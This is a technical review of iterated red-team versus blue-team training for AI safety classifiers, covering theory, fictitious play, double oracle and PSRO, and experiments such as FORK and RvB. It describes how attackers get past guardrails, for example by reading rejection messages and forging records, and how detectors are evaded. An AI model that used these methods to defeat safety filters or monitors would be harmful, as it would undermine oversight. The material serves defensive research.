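The bound gets worse if the original data don't match the attacks the classifier will face. Shirali and colleagues add a term 8εd, where d is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers, between how often the pair disagrees on one distribution and how often it disagrees on the other. With ε = 5%, even d = 0.1 adds four percentage points to the bound. A safety team should expect some mismatch, because its initial data rarely resemble those attacks.

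A blue team that deploys only its newest classifier doesn't get this guarantee either, because the guarantee applies to the vote. Equal weighting also dilutes the original data. By the tenth classifier, the original examples make up a tenth of the mixture, so a classifier with an overall error of 5% could get half of them wrong. Keeping a larger fixed weight on ordinary traffic would limit this problem.

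### How old mistakes come back

Further rounds can't push the guaranteed error below order ε². Shirali and colleagues prove this by constructing a sequence of classifiers that all meet the training requirement and make the same mistake.

In an example with ε = 5% and 3,200 equally common items, every classifier gets the same item wrong, along with 39 others. For the first 40 classifiers, those 39 are different each time. The shared item makes up 2.5% of each earlier classifier's errors, so a new classifier can miss it again and stay within its 5% allowance.

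By then the mixture contains 40 sets of errors, and at least one has a weight of no more than 2.5%. The blue team's next fit can bring back the old classifier that made those errors. Getting that whole set wrong adds at most 2.5% to its weighted error, and its mistakes on the rest of the mixture add at most another 2.5%, so the total is at most 5% and the fit still passes. This is forgetting by dilution, in which the attack stays in the log but has too little weight to make the fit fail. The red team reports the errors again and the blue team raises their weight, but another old classifier can then return in the same way.

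Every classifier in the sequence gets the shared item wrong, so any weighted vote among them does too. The vote's error is therefore at least ε²/8, regardless of how many rounds the teams play or how the blue team weights the classifiers.

The proof shows that such a sequence is possible, but a real series of rounds may do much better. At ε = 5%, the lower bound is 0.03% and the three-round guarantee is 2.75%, 88 times as large. Because the constants differ this much, an error of order ε² need not be close to 0.25%, and later rounds might still reduce it usefully within that range.

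A more elaborate design reduces the error to order ε³. The blue team runs three rounds and takes a majority vote, then treats the vote as a single classifier and asks the red team for its errors. It adds these to the original data, runs three more rounds, and repeats the process once more. The final filter is a majority vote of the three votes and requires nine classifiers. The proven bound is 543ε³ when the original data match. At ε = 5%, the bound is 6.8%, which is worse than a single classifier. It beats the simpler design's 11ε² only when ε is below about 2%. Shirali and colleagues also prove a lower bound of ε³/2, so this design can't guarantee that the error falls faster than order ε³.

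Another option is to change the classifier directly, using a method close to boosting that adds a new component each round to correct the mistakes of the earlier ones. In theory, the error shrinks exponentially. But the method needs samples from the full range of items and a weight for every possible item, and a team that filters free text can't provide these.

### What disputed labels do to the mixture

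Some items have no reliable label, perhaps because reviewers disagree about whether a request is harmful. Suppose 10% of items are labeled at random, with either label equally likely. Any classifier gets about half of these wrong, or 5% of all items. If its mistakes on the clear items add at most another 1%, at least five-sixths of the errors that the red team reports come from the randomly labeled items. The next mixture is half original data and half reported errors, so the share of randomly labeled items rises from 10% to about 47% or more after one round.

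A better learner makes the problem worse, because it leaves fewer clear mistakes to report. Shirali and colleagues prove that the disputed items keep a substantial share of the mixture for a number of rounds proportional to δ/ε, where δ is their original share. The classifier may then do badly on the clear cases. A blue team should therefore send disputed attacks to more reviewers before adding them to the log, and leave out any that the reviewers still can't agree on.

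### Simulated rounds

Shirali and colleagues simulated the rounds on two public datasets to find out whether stalling happens outside the constructed sequence. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and kept only the images it classified correctly, which guaranteed that a perfect classifier existed. They then trained new networks of the same design, each time giving more weight to images that earlier networks had misclassified. Over 100 runs of 25 rounds, the average error of the majority vote levelled off above zero. It did the same in 50 runs on a set of sentence pairs, though with more fluctuation.

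The paper's correlations don't support its conclusion that good runs stay good, which it infers from the spread between runs staying about the same from round to round. On CIFAR-10, a run's error at round 4 had almost no relation to its error at round 25 (r = 0.18). A better predictor was how closely the run resembled the constructed sequence, in which any mistake that two classifiers share is also a mistake of the majority vote. The correlation between this resemblance at round 4 and the final error was 0.46, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation, and it was 0.68 on the sentence pairs. So shared mistakes probably contribute to real stalling, although small networks that never fit their data perfectly could also level off for other reasons.

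### Offensive messages, 2019

Between 2019 and 2021, three projects tested accumulating attacks from human attackers, on language models much smaller than current ones. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) started with a filter trained on Wikipedia comments. Crowdworkers wrote messages that they considered offensive but the filter marked as safe. Each of the three rounds collected 1,000 successful attacks, and the project then retrained the filter on the Wikipedia comments plus all attacks so far. From round 2, an attack had to fool both the original filter and the latest one.

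For comparison, other filters trained on 3,000 offensive messages that people had written with no filter to beat. The table gives the F1 scores for detecting offensive messages:

| Test data | Original filter | With 3,000 ordinary offensive messages | With 3,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks from all three rounds | 0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Wikipedia comments | 83.4 | 82.1 | 78.0 |

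The original filter scored zero because the set contains only attacks that had already fooled it. Comparing the other two columns is more informative and shows that the filter learned things from attacks that it did not learn from ordinary offensive messages. The final filter still missed half of the held-out attacks from round 3, even though it had trained on others from that round.

The update made the filter better at recognizing offensive language but also stricter, and its performance on the Wikipedia comments got worse. The final filter caught 86% of the offensive ones, up from 82%, but the share of blocked comments that were harmless rose from 15% to 29%. There were about two and a half times as many false alarms.

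There was also some forgetting. All 100 held-out attacks from round 3 had fooled the filter trained through round 2, but the filter trained only through round 1 caught 22 of them. The newer filter had trained on all of the older one's data plus another round. Some of the difference may come from ordinary variation between training runs, but adding data clearly didn't preserve the ability to catch everything the older filter could.

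When attackers could send only single messages, their average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 in round 1 to 2.56 in round 2 and 1.6 in round 3. Dinan and colleagues then let people reply within a conversation, where earlier messages can make a harmless-looking sentence offensive. The average score against the final filter rose to 2.89, so allowing a wider set of attacks undid much of the filter's improvement.

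### Hate speech over four rounds

The hate-speech classifier that Kiela and colleagues described went through four larger rounds, detailed in *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020). Twenty trained annotators wrote 41,255 entries, including harmless ones meant to cause false alarms. From round 2 on, half of the entries were small edits of existing ones, and the edits usually changed the correct label.

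Vidgen and colleagues used held-out data to choose how many times to include each round's entries in the training mixture. They settled on five times for round 1, a hundred for round 2 and once for round 3, so round 2 made up roughly 60% of the mixture and round 3 less than 1%.

The next table shows the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless entries. About half of each test set came from annotators whose work was not in the training data, so each set is a partial test against new attackers.

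| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 only | 92.2 | 62.9 | 47.7 | 52.4 |
| Round 4 only | 72.3 | 76.8 | 77.2 | 69.6 |
| Original data and round 1 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Original data and rounds 1–2 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Original data and rounds 1–3 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

Keeping earlier attacks in the training data prevented forgetting here. A classifier trained on round 4 alone scored 72.3 on round 1, whereas the cumulative classifiers stayed above 90. On the unseen round 4 entries, adding round 2 to the training data raised the score by about 14 points, but adding round 3 raised it by only about one, which is close to the variation between training runs.

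The share of entries that fooled the current classifier followed a similar course, at 54.7%, 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7%. Although the share barely changed between the last two rounds, the classifier could still have been improving, because the attacks were getting harder. The annotators had become more skilled, and in the later rounds they took ideas from real hateful content online.

Reviewers also agreed less about labels. Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 when reviewers agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, fell from 0.815 in round 2 to 0.55 and then 0.52. Part of the fall probably came from a larger share of subtle hostility, on which people disagree more. Experts reviewed the disputed entries, but the theory predicts that unreliable labels will come to dominate the training mixture under these conditions.

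On HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 test cases, accuracy rose from 60% for the first classifier to 95% for the last. The second classifier recognised 91% of the hateful cases but wrongly flagged 33% of the harmless ones. The last classifier wrongly flagged 7%. HateCheck is not a fully independent test, because the annotators' instructions in round 2 targeted similar weaknesses. Its cases are also deliberately difficult, so the result doesn't establish a false-alarm rate for ordinary traffic.

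### Twenty rounds with a control group

Neither project could separate the effect of updating the filter from the effect of collecting difficult examples. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) separated the two for a different task, judging whether a passage implies a statement. In each of three groups, crowdworkers wrote 550 statements per round for 20 rounds. One group had no model to fool, another faced a model that never changed, and the third faced a model retrained each round on everything that group had written. Other workers checked the labels, and the researchers discarded statements without strong agreement, including over a third of those written against the retrained model.

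The main test used about 1,000 statements that experts had written without trying to fool a model, so it measured general accuracy and not resistance to attack. For the first four rounds, the data from the group with no model gave the best results. By round 20, the data from the group with the updated model were best. They gave 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people, and 26% fewer errors than the no-model group's data.

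When Wallace and colleagues trained another type of language model on each group's data, accuracy was 83.1% for the group with no model to fool, 84.6% for the group with the fixed model and 85.8% for the group with the updated one. Just over half of the 2.7-point improvement came from having any model to fool, and the rest from updating it. On two outside test sets with different passages, training on any of the three groups' data gave about the same accuracy as no extra training.

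The theorem that guarantees no progress beyond order ε² after three rounds assumes unlimited data in every round. Each round here supplied only a few hundred usable statements, so these results need not conflict with it. Later rounds helped at least partly by making the training set bigger and more varied. The theorem is therefore not a reason for a blue team with small rounds to stop after three.

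### A guardrail that accumulates rules

In *RvB*, the blue team accumulates written rules instead of training data, and a guard model reads all of them when it screens a request. Over four rounds, the defence success rate rose from 0% to 45%. The red team's successful attacks took an average of 1.50 attempts at first and 11.09 at the end.

In each round, the red team searches for attacks on the guardrail from the previous round, and the blue team writes new rules only afterwards. The 45% therefore shows that rules from earlier rounds hindered new searches by the same red team, not only attacks that the rules already covered. The red team still succeeded on 55% of its goals.

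However, that red team hardly changed between rounds. It used the same models throughout, started each round without memory of earlier ones, and had at most 30 attempts per goal. Because the guardrail kept accumulating rules, one would expect the defence rate to rise even if the rules only covered more of a fixed set of attacks. Allowing more attempts could also lower the 45%. The average number of attempts understates the red team's effort because it leaves out the goals on which the red team failed, but by the estimates in *RvB* the whole final round cost only $4.31 in model usage, which would not deter a serious attacker.

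Later guardrails also blocked more of the attacks from every earlier round, which is good evidence against forgetting but weaker evidence of general robustness, since the blue team had written its rules from those same attacks. The false-alarm rate stayed near zero on harmless requests that a language model had generated to check the rules, but it might be higher on real users' borderline requests.

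The tests on outside benchmarks add little evidence. On JailbreakBench, the share of attacks blocked rose from 96% to 99%, or three more prompts in a sample of 100. The initial guardrail blocked 96% of those fixed prompts, but it had blocked none of the red team's goals in round 1, when the attacker could keep trying until something worked.

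## How an opponent pool defines a target

Instead of a log of attacks, a blue team can keep an opponent pool, a store of saved attackers, and train against random draws from it. If the pool holds K attackers and the blue team draws attacker aᵢ with probability wᵢ, the loss of a classifier c is

L(c) = w₁ l(a₁, c) + … + w_K l(a_K, c)

where l(aᵢ, c) is its loss against aᵢ alone. A single attacker who chose among the K strategies with the same probabilities would cause the same loss, so a pool with fixed members and weights is one stationary opponent. The weights matter as much as the members, because they decide which filter the blue team learns.

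### Equal weights in the filter game

Suppose the blue team in the filter game starts with F1 again, but now keeps every attack the red team finds and gives each the same weight. The average miss rates are:

| Pool | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| A2, A3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| A1, A2, A3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The red team's best attack on F1 is A2, and the blue team switches to F2. The red team adds A3 to the pool, and the blue team chooses F3, which misses 30% of the pool. The red team then adds A1, which F3 misses 90% of the time, and the blue team chooses F4. Every attack gets through F4 40% of the time, so the red team gains nothing by switching attacks, and neither team changes its choice after the third update.

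The blue team's training loss rises from 0.3 to 0.4 in the last update, while its worst-case loss falls from 0.9 to 0.4. A team that judged its filters by their loss on the current pool would conclude that the update had made them worse.

Equal weighting works here because the pool holds one copy of each attack. If the red team submits three slightly different versions of A1, F1 becomes the best choice again, as it did when the log held A1 three times. A blue team that uses equal weights therefore has to decide which attacks count as the same, and this decision affects the result as much as training does.

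### When no single filter is good enough

Without F4, the blue team must choose among F1, F2 and F3. These tie at 50% against the full pool, but each lets some attack through 90% of the time. The chosen filter is therefore not robust, even though the target is stationary, the pool contains every attack and the blue team has minimised its loss exactly.

More rounds can't fix this. The blue team can randomise among the three filters, as before, or look for a richer class of filters, for example by combining the three scores into one and resetting the threshold to keep the same false-alarm rate. Whether the combined score produces anything like F4 depends on how much the three filters' mistakes overlap.

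Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) prove in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that, for a broad class of classifiers, the game between classifier and attacker has no pure equilibrium, meaning that no classifier and attack are best replies to each other. Their attacker can move each item a limited distance and incurs a small penalty for every item it moves, so its best reply is to move only the items close enough to the decision boundary to cross it. This clears all the harmful items from the strip just inside the harmful side. Whatever remains there is harmless, so the classifier's best reply is to relabel the strip. The attack is then no longer the best reply to the new classifier.

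Without the penalty, the game can have a trivial equilibrium in which the attacker pushes every item towards the boundary, even when it gains nothing by doing so. The equilibrium that Balcan and colleagues found also depends on moves that gain the attacker nothing. In both games, the attacker can move harmless items too, so the theorem doesn't carry over directly to safety filters.

Pinot and colleagues also prove that a random mixture can beat any single classifier in the worst case. The mixture gives most of the weight to the original classifier and the rest to a second one, which is the best reply to the strongest attack on the first. In their small illustration, eight attacks succeed against the original classifier and seven after it trains on them. An equal mixture lets through 6.5 on average. It creates some new openings, but many attacks work only half the time.

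Their experiment on the CIFAR10 photographs is less convincing. The mixture used an adversarially trained network 80% of the time and a second network 20% of the time. Its accuracy under one type of attack was 55%, against 42% for a single adversarially trained network. But an attacker could attack only the first network. If that network is as robust as the single one, the mixture's accuracy would be at most 0.8 × 42% + 20% = 54%. For the other type of attack at its largest budget, the same calculation gives at most 48%, and the reported accuracy was 53%. The attacks tested were therefore probably not the strongest ones against the mixture, and the true benefit is smaller than reported.

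*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that approximate equilibria exist in a closely related game when both sides can randomise. At equilibrium, an attacker who knows the classifier's probabilities does no better than one who knows nothing about the classifier.

These results count one attempt per item, a serious limitation for a safety filter. A fixed filter that blocks a request will block it again, but a randomised mixture picks one of its filters at random on every attempt. If each of the three filters always gives the same answer to the same request, a request that only one of them misses gets through the mixture a third of the time, and there is an 87% chance that at least one of five attempts does. The owner could assign each account one filter, but attackers can open several accounts. A richer filter is usually the better solution where one exists.

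### Fictitious play

A pool needs a rule for adding members and setting weights. The oldest is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed at the RAND Corporation in *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions* (1949). It needs a payoff matrix and a starting move, and then repeats two steps:

1. The red team chooses the attack with the highest average miss rate against all the filters used so far.
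2. The blue team chooses the filter with the lowest average miss rate against all the attacks used so far.

An attack chosen in ten earlier rounds has ten times the weight of an attack chosen in one. The method assumes perfect searches, because both sides choose from the full matrix. According to *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* (Berger, 2007), Brown had the players move alternately, as red and blue teams do, but most later work studies simultaneous moves.

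Julia Robinson proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (1951) that the method works for every finite zero-sum game, with either order of moves. Her proof keeps a running total of each attack's miss rates against all the filters used so far, and of each filter's miss rates against all the attacks used so far. G(t) is the largest attack total minus the smallest filter total after t rounds. The value of the game lies between these two totals divided by t, so the teams can stop once G(t)/t is below their tolerance, which Robinson showed always happens eventually.

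She argues by induction on the size of the matrix. A 1-by-1 game is trivial, because both totals are the same. Now assume that the result holds for every smaller game, choose a tolerance ε, and divide the rounds into stretches of length t*, long enough for the averages in any smaller game to come within ε/2 of each other. There are two cases:

- Every filter and every attack was a best reply at some point in the stretch. Each total was then level with the best one recently, and no total can change by more than a per round, where a is the largest entry in the matrix. It follows that G is at most 4at* at the end of the stretch.
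- Some filter or attack was never a best reply. The teams could have deleted it without changing their play, so they were in effect playing a smaller game, and G grew by less than εt*/2.

After t rounds, G is therefore at most about 4at* + εt/2, which is less than εt once t is large enough.

The proof guarantees very little about speed, because t* depends on the speed in smaller games, which depends on still smaller ones. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives the implied rate as t^(−1/(m + n − 2)) for m filters and n attacks. With ten of each, halving the gap could take 262,144 times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate is t^(−1/2), which would halve the gap in four times as many rounds. Wang disproved this with a 10-by-10 game in which the gap shrinks no faster than t^(−1/3), even though no ties occur after the first step.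 *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) shows that the exponent can be arbitrarily close to zero.

Karlin's rate does hold for a generalised form of rock-paper-scissors, according to *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026). The filter game without F4 is a game of this kind, and in it only the averages converge. Suppose the blue team starts with F1 and both teams break ties in favour of the lowest number. The teams then go through the same loop as in plain alternation, and the blue team returns to F1 once all three filters have done equally well. The averages are exactly at equilibrium after every third round, but every filter the blue team deploys is open to an attack that succeeds 90% of the time.

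With F4 available, fictitious play selects it in the fourth round. The red team then repeats one attack until a specialist does better against the log, and the blue team briefly switches to that specialist. The blue team's successive runs of F4 last 1, 1, 3, 4 and 7 rounds. The share of rounds with F4 tends to one, but the blue team keeps switching back to a specialist, so a team that stopped at an arbitrary round could still deploy the wrong filter.

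### Why low regret gives an equilibrium

Fictitious play is one of many methods whose averages approach equilibrium. A short derivation covers all of them. Let c₁, …, c_T be the filters and a₁, …, a_T the attacks over T rounds. The two sides' total regrets are

R_blue = Σ l(aₜ, cₜ) − min over c of Σ l(aₜ, c)

R_red = max over a of Σ l(a, cₜ) − Σ l(aₜ, cₜ)

When we add the two, the losses that actually occurred cancel. Dividing by T gives

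(R_blue + R_red) / T = max over a of l(a, c̄) − min over c of l(ā, c)

Here c̄ is the filter that picks one of the T saved filters at random for each request, and ā is the attacker that picks one of the T attacks at random. The right-hand side is the equilibrium gap, the difference between the most an attacker can get against c̄ and the least a filter can lose against ā. The value of the game lies between those two numbers, so the exploitability of c̄ is at most the sum of the average regrets. If both total regrets grow no faster than √T, the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T.

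The three-filter loop is a simple check. The blue team loses 0.9 per round, while any fixed filter would have lost 0.5, so its regret is 0.4 per round. The red team's regret is −0.4 because it did better by changing attacks than any fixed attack would have done. The two regrets sum to zero, and the equal mixture of F1, F2 and F3 is an equilibrium. If we add F4 to the list, the blue team's regret rises to 0.5 and the gap becomes 0.1, the difference between the mixture's worst-case loss of 0.5 and F4's 0.4.

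A red team that finds the strongest attack on the current filter in every round never has positive regret, since no fixed attack could have done better. The exploitability of c̄ is then at most the blue team's average regret. If the red team's attacks fall short of the strongest by ε on average, the bound rises by ε. So the blue team needs a learning rule whose regret stays low against any sequence of attacks, such as one that keeps running totals and suitably penalises extreme mixtures. Refitting to the whole log doesn't keep regret low, since in the two-family game it lost every round, while either fixed filter would have lost only half.

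Averaging the weights of several neural networks gives a different classifier from c̄, and the derivation doesn't cover it.

The bound also needs the game to be zero-sum, or equivalent to a zero-sum game, because otherwise the losses don't cancel. Lloyd Shapley gave the standard counterexample in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1963). Each player has three strategies, and the averages from fictitious play never converge. In a filter version of this type of game, a blue team gets credit only for attacks that its own filter blocks. Filter F1 blocks attack A1 but lets A2 through. The model behind the filter refuses A3 on its own, so neither team scores on that attack. The other filters follow the same pattern in rotation.

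The blue team then always chooses the filter for the most common attack so far, and the red team always chooses the attack that gets through the most common filter so far. Neither side switches until the opponent's new choice outnumbers the previous favourite over the whole history. Each run of the same move is therefore longer than the last, by a factor that doesn't shrink towards one, and the averages keep swinging, so a scoring rule that looks harmless can remove the guarantee.

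### Double oracle

Fictitious play keeps every past move in the average, including bad early ones. The double oracle algorithm, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) introduced in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, recalculates the weights every round. An oracle here is any procedure that finds a best reply to a given mixture of opponents. The algorithm needs one for each side, and a starting filter and attack. It then repeats these steps:

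1. Solve the restricted game, in which each team may use only the strategies found so far. The result is a mixture of filters and a mixture of attacks.
2. Find the best filter, out of all possible filters, against this mixture of attacks. Its loss is a lower bound on the value of the full game.
3. Find the best attack, out of all possible attacks, against this mixture of filters. Its success rate is an upper bound on the value.
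4. Stop if the bounds are close enough. Otherwise add the new filter and the new attack to the restricted game.

The lower bound holds because no filter does better against this mixture of attacks than the best reply, so the red team can guarantee at least the lower bound by using the mixture. The upper bound holds for the same reason with the roles reversed. If neither best reply is new, both yield exactly the value of the restricted game, so the two bounds are equal and the mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game. In a finite game, this must happen eventually, because the teams run out of new strategies.

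The next table follows the algorithm through the filter game from F1 and A1:

| Filters found | Attacks found | Value of restricted game | Lower bound | Upper bound | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | A1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | A2 |
| F1 | A1, A2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | F2 |
| F1, F2 | A1, A2 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.77 | A3 |
| F1, F2 | A1, A2, A3 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.63 | F3 |
| F1, F2, F3 | A1, A2, A3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | F4 |
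| All four | A1, A2, A3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | None |

Double oracle had to find every filter and attack here, so it saved no work over solving the full game at once. It does better in games where most strategies are never useful. McMahan and colleagues tested it on a robot crossing a room while an adversary places a sensor to watch it. With 136 possible placements, the algorithm finished in 30 iterations. Each iteration adds at most one placement, so most of the 136 never entered the restricted game.

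Exact copies of an attack don't change the weights in the restricted game, because the copies share the weight that one version would have had. But these weights can lead the blue team to add a filter that misses known attacks. In the fourth row, the red team's mixture puts a third of its weight on A2, two-thirds on A3 and none on A1, because A3 does better than A1 against both F1 and F2. The blue team therefore adds F3, which misses 90% of A1, even though A1 has been in the pool from the start. With equal weights on the same three attacks, the blue team would have chosen F4 immediately. The blue team should therefore deploy its mixture of filters from the restricted game, not the newest filter.

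The stopping test depends on the quality of the searches, and a small gap between the bounds is good evidence only if the red team's search is strong. Suppose the red team can't find A3. Its best available reply in the third row is then one of the two attacks it already has, so both bounds are 0.37 and the algorithm reports an equilibrium, although the true worst case of that mixture is 0.77.

### Games that double oracle solves slowly

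The double oracle algorithm stops after a finite number of iterations, but that number can be exponential in the size of the game's description, even when the equilibrium is very simple. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) prove this in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*.

In the paper's main example, each player picks a whole number from 0 to n − 1. The higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to pick the highest number. But if the largest number found so far is 5, the best reply is at most 6, since a larger number can't win the extra point. The largest number in the restricted game therefore rises by at most one per iteration. If each player writes the number as 20 binary digits, there are more than a million numbers. From random starting points, the algorithm then takes hundreds of thousands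 of iterations on average, and it doesn't get close to equilibrium early.

A red team could behave like this if the best attack on each filter were only slightly more elaborate than the previous attack. Both teams would improve every round, and no one could tell from the results how many rounds remained.

The result doesn't apply to every game. This example only works because neither player sees the other's digits. For zero-sum games in which both players see the full state, the proofs also assume that the algorithm breaks ties in the worst possible way. Zhang and Sandholm note that in practice, tens or hundreds of iterations have been enough for strong play even in very large games. They also give a guessing game in which reaching an exact equilibrium takes exponentially many iterations, but the distance from equilibrium falls in inverse proportion to the number of iterations. A blue team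 that only needs an approximate equilibrium may therefore need far fewer iterations than the worst case.

### Policy-space response oracles

Neither algorithm can run as stated on language models, because nobody can list all possible attacks or compute an exact best reply. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) replaced the exact oracles with reinforcement learning in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, policy-space response oracles or PSRO, stores trained policies instead of single moves. For a red-team exercise, one epoch would work as follows:

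1. Play every saved attacker against every saved filter and record the average results in a table.
2. Apply a rule, which Lanctot and colleagues call a meta-strategy solver, to turn the table into weights for each side's pool.
3. Train a new attacker against filters drawn from the blue team's pool, and a new filter against attackers drawn from the red team's pool. The pools and weights stay fixed during training, so each learner faces a stationary problem.
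4. Add both to the pools, fill in the missing entries of the table and start the next epoch.

Different weighting rules turn PSRO into older algorithms. Putting all the weight on the newest opponent gives plain alternation, equal weights give fictitious play, and weights taken from the equilibrium of the table give double oracle. *FORK* (Man and colleagues) uses rules of this kind to weight past opponents.

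Lanctot and colleagues criticise both of the last two rules. Equal weights do not reflect how strong the pool's members are, so training may keep producing the same best reply. Equilibrium weights lead a policy to overfit to the opponents that the equilibrium uses, and it may then play badly against the rest. Their compromise mixes in some uniform sampling so that every member has a minimum weight. In the fourth row of the double oracle table, this would give A1 some weight again, but the blue team would prefer F4 to F3 only if the uniform part exceeded 62.5%. A small minimum weight therefore reduces the blind spot without necessarily changing which filter wins.

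*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) applies the approach to language models. It builds a population of red-team policies with different attack strategies, weights them using equilibrium solvers and fictitious play, and adds a measure of attack diversity. Diversity matters because fifty attackers that all use the same family of attacks are hardly better than one.

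The table also takes many tests to fill in, and its entries are only estimates. With 20 filters and 20 attackers, it has 400 entries. If the blue team tests each pairing with 100 independent attempts, a true miss rate of 40% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. That is half the difference between F4 and the equal mixture of specialists, so chance alone could change which filters get the weight.

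Training a new policy from scratch in every epoch is slow, and much of the training time goes into relearning basic skills. Lanctot and colleagues therefore also describe a parallel version, which trains a fixed number of policies at once and periodically refreshes each learner's copies of the others. The parallel version is faster, but the opponents change during training, so the target is no longer strictly stationary.

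The most important approximation is the learned best reply. If a new attacker fails to beat the blue team's mixture, the mixture may be near equilibrium, or the attacker may have been trained too briefly or from a poor starting model. The table can't show which, because it contains only attackers that have already been trained.

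## What opponent pools have achieved in experiments

In experiments, filters trained against several kinds of attacker have resisted new attacks much better than ordinary filters. Training against saved older versions of a single attacker has helped less.

### A guardrail trained against its past attackers

FORK, a guardrail built by Man and colleagues, comes close to applying policy-space response oracles to a safety classifier. It screens each action that an AI agent proposes, such as a payment, and issues a public message whenever it rejects one. The message can help an honest user fix the request, but the attacker reads it too. For example, an attacker who learns from the message that a new payee must appear in two transaction records can forge the second record.

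Man and colleagues wrote 65 pairs of training tasks. Each pair has a harmless and a harmful goal in the same simulated environment, so the guardrail can't tell them apart by the type of action alone. The researchers updated the attacker and the guardrail in turn, four times each, starting both with no learned instructions. To choose opponents, they recorded how often each saved attacker beat each saved guardrail, solved the table for its equilibrium mixtures, and drew up to three opponents per round from those mixtures. They also gave every saved version a small minimum weight.

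They then repeated the training with one part changed at a time. The table shows results on 474 new scenarios, in which the attacker adapts to the guardrail's messages.

| Guardrail | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% |
| Untrained, fixed rejection message | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Untrained, explanatory messages | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Trained, full method | 31.1% | 68.4% |
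| Trained against the latest opponent only | 36.2% | 67.5% |
| Trained against an attacker that never evolves | 35.8% | 64.2% |
| Trained against an attacker that can't read the messages | 39.5% | 61.9% |

Replacing the opponent pool with only the latest opponent raised attack success by 5.1 percentage points. In this test, letting the attacker evolve lowered attack success only when the pool was also used.

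But Man and colleagues trained each version only once. If each version had faced its own independent sample of scenarios, the 5.1-point difference would have a standard error of about 3 points, not counting variation between training runs. All the versions faced the same scenarios, which probably makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The advantage is plausible but not firmly established.

Two other changes affected attack success more than the pool did. Hiding the messages from the training attacker raised it by 8.4 points, and running the same learned instructions on Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of the smaller Qwen3-32B lowered it from 31.1% to 22.1%.

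The fully trained guardrail blocked attacks only about as well as the untrained one with a fixed message that explained nothing. But training let the guardrail give useful explanations without the extra breaches that an untrained guardrail's explanations caused, and agents completed about ten points more of their harmless tasks.

### Four rounds, two useful updates

Man and colleagues also tested every saved attacker against every saved guardrail on the 65 training pairs. Averaged over the attackers, attack success was 51.0% against the initial guardrail, 36.5% after its first update and 32.7% after its second, and then stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%. They deployed the second update, which had the lowest average and the lowest worst case (35.9%). The last two guardrail updates therefore brought no further improvement, but the later attackers helped to select the version to deploy.

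Each new attacker improved only slightly on its predecessor, beating the current guardrail on one to three more task pairs. No attacker was the strongest against every guardrail, which is a reason to keep earlier attackers as well as the latest.

There may also have been some forgetting that the flat average does not show. The second attacker succeeded 31.2% of the time against the second guardrail. It was the strongest saved attacker against the third guardrail, so it must have succeeded there at least as often as the newest attacker, which succeeded 39.1% of the time. The third guardrail was therefore more vulnerable to this attacker than the second had been, by about five task pairs, even though the attacker was in the pool. That difference could be chance, and the attacker may have been left out of training because a round draws at most three opponents. Still, keeping an attacker in the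 pool does not guarantee that later guardrails can stop it.

All of these cross-play results come from the training tasks, and Man and colleagues used the same results to choose the guardrail. Its average of 32.7% therefore probably makes it look slightly better than it is.

### A pool with several kinds of attacker

The saved attackers in FORK all descend from one starting point. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, built a more varied pool for a different kind of classifier, IO-AI, which detects Twitter accounts that belong to state-backed influence operations. IO-AI reads an account's posts one at a time and, after each, flags the account, passes it as genuine or waits for another post. The simulated attackers choose the emotion of each post, whether to write or retweet, and how long to wait before the next one. A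 frozen language model writes the text.

Tian and Rizoiu trained attackers from three starting points. At the start, some only imitated real campaigns, some had also learned to attract engagement, and some had also learned to evade a fixed detector. From each starting point, the researchers trained one attacker to evade detection, one to seek engagement and one to do both. Each of these nine attackers trained against its own detector in a separate game. In a tenth game, the attacker kept imitating real campaigns and only the detector learned.

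Within each game, the attacker and detector take turns updating. With a set probability, the attacker trains against a randomly chosen past version of the detector, and the detector trains on a randomly chosen batch of the attacker's past behaviour. Otherwise, each trains against its current opponent.

Old behaviour can be reused with a new detector because these attackers react very little to the detector. They learn only whether it is still monitoring them. Tian and Rizoiu also generate every account history to its full length, so a new detector can read as much of it as it needs. Reusing old behaviour wouldn't work for an attacker that reads refusals and adapts, as in FORK.

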